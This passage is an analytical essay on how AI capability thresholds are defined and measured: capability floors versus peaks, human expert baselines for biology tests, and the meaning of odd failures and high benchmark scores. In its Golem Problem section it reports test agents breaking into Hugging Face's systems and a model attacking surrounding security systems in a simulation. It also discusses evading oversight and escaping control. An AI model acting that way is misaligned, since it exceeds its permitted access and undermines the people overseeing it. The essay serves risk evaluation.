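| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

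The grid's general column listed ChatGPT at the Emerging level and no systems at any higher level. "Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so the baseline for writing English includes only people fluent in English.

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on *most* tasks. In their newer paper, Morris and colleagues describe the level as a floor, which is a different standard. A system at the 99th percentile on nine skills and the 20th on the tenth could be a Virtuoso under the "most tasks" rule but would fall below Competent under the floor rule.

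Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the floor and the peaks. Companies' safety frameworks currently look for peaks, such as a sudden gain in hacking ability. Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor is an early warning, because complex attacks require several abilities at once and because stronger general abilities make dangerous peaks more likely. But someone tracking only the floor could miss a peak like Astra's.

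This proposal is sensible, but for most dangers the floor shouldn't cover all skills. An AI that can't fold laundry is no less able to attack a bank. For a cyberattack, the relevant floor is the weakest skill the attack requires. If an attack needed all three of the skills that Irregular tested and Astra's success rates carried over, it would succeed about 52% of the time, held back only by Astra's weakness at avoiding detection. Improvement in that skill would then be the most important to watch for, even though it wouldn't produce a new peak.

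Morris and colleagues give two opposing hypotheses about whether a more even capability profile would make an AI safer. One is that uneven systems pose less risk of escaping human control, because they depend on people to fill the gaps in their abilities. The other, which they call the "Golem Problem", is that a system with superhuman technical skill but little common sense may pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call for research on how unevenness affects real risks.

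Both hypotheses could be right, because they concern different risks. An AI's need for human help is good protection against it acting alone, but not against a criminal willing to provide that help. The risk also depends on which skill the AI lacks. An AI that can't plan beyond a day is less likely to take over a company's computers, while one that can't recognise a hospital's network may damage it by accident.

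An incident in 2026 shows why the Golem Problem is a serious concern. While OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation with some of the hardest tasks from that test. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, so greater skill doesn't always bring more of this behaviour. The difference may be due more to Astra's training to respect limits than to more even abilities.

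### Whether "human-level" is the wrong threshold

The case against human-level thresholds starts from the premise that an AI's lack of some human ability is reassuring only if the AI would need that ability to cause harm. Deep Blue, for example, probably understood chess less well than Kasparov in many ways, but it beat him by searching through far more moves.

Reaching human level is not always dangerous either. One AI that matched an average researcher and cost the same to run would have about as much effect as hiring one more person. The effect would be much larger if a company could run 100,000 copies, or if each copy worked 50 times as fast. A threshold based only on skill leaves out the number of copies and their speed.

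Critics therefore want each test to target the ability that causes the harm. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds come close to this. Its cyberattack threshold applies when a model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", regardless of how the model's skills compare with a person's. Its lower threshold for loss of control applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to seriously undermine human control.

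These definitions address the right thing but are hard to test. To estimate expected harm, a company has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail without AI, and how much damage the rest would do. OpenAI's cyber definition is easier to test because it describes specific actions, though people can still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

Human comparisons have advantages. Most people have some idea of what a research engineer does, so a threshold based on one is easier to explain to a government or a board. Developers can also give people and models the same tasks. For questions about jobs, human performance is the relevant measure. Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven AI is more likely to work alongside people, while smoother AI may have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than workers, and then replace them rapidly.

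The best defence of human-level thresholds is that a shortage of skilled people already limits some harms. If only a few hundred people can design a new biological weapon, AI that can do their part of the work removes an important barrier. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to those people for this reason, so here the human comparison targets the ability that causes the harm. The comparison works less well for AI research, where a system can speed up the work without being able to do all of it.

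### Where the human scores come from

Even a well-chosen threshold depends on the quality of the human baseline. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model reaches its High threshold for biology. In three of them, the passing mark is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile.

| Test | Experts | Passing mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
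| Virology problems | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Small groups make these marks uncertain. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. If the 12 were a random sample of all such experts, the third best would have a 90% chance of falling between the 56th and 93rd percentiles of the whole group. With 36 experts, the same range for the eighth best would be about the 67th to the 88th percentile. Real samples also include only people who had the time and were willing to take part.

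The virology mark looks low partly because of the scoring. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. If the judgements were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 75% of the time would get credit on 24% of questions with five statements (0.75⁵). At 90% per statement, the score would be 59%, so a moderate advantage in knowledge can look like a huge one.

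OpenAI got the 80% mark for hands-on knowledge by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question. Groups usually do better than their individual members. For example, if three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. So a model could beat most of the experts and still miss this mark.

Astra is also trained to decline some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, it answered 38 correctly and refused 16. OpenAI counts the refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit of 90%. If we leave them out, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra passes either way.

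More seriously, the tests compare a model with experts, while the threshold concerns how much a model helps novices. A model could diagnose a failed experiment better than a virologist and still be little help to someone who can't handle the equipment. The direct test is to give novices laboratory tasks, some with AI and some without. OpenAI says more studies of this kind could change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

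There may be no useful human score for the most advanced biological abilities. OpenAI has three new tests, including one on predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. It set provisional passing marks for them with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that this was difficult. The marks are expert opinions about what level would be worrying, not measurements of human performance.

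### What one failure or one high score can prove

Because Chilson and Schwitzgebel view AI as a strange intelligence, they argue that one odd failure doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad abilities beyond that kind of task.

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games with a trick that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, and the program didn't respond to the threat. A human player with that weakness could hardly have become a champion, but the program could still beat champions who didn't know the trick.

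Their argument has a limit, because if supporters of a system could dismiss every failure as strange, nothing would count as evidence against its general intelligence. Repeated failures on varied tests of the same skill are good evidence of a real weakness, and they matter most when an important task depends on that skill. Pelrine's wins don't show that the program is bad at Go in general, but they are a strong reason to doubt that it would beat someone who knows the trick.

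High scores also need careful interpretation because they may partly reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, on a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain Astra's whole drop from 100%.

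While working on the newer flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported, so it can't simply have remembered them from published work. These successes show that it can sometimes make such discoveries, though they are little evidence of how often. Even occasional success may be enough to create a safety risk. A model that succeeds at an attack only 5% of the time looks weak on a test, but someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.
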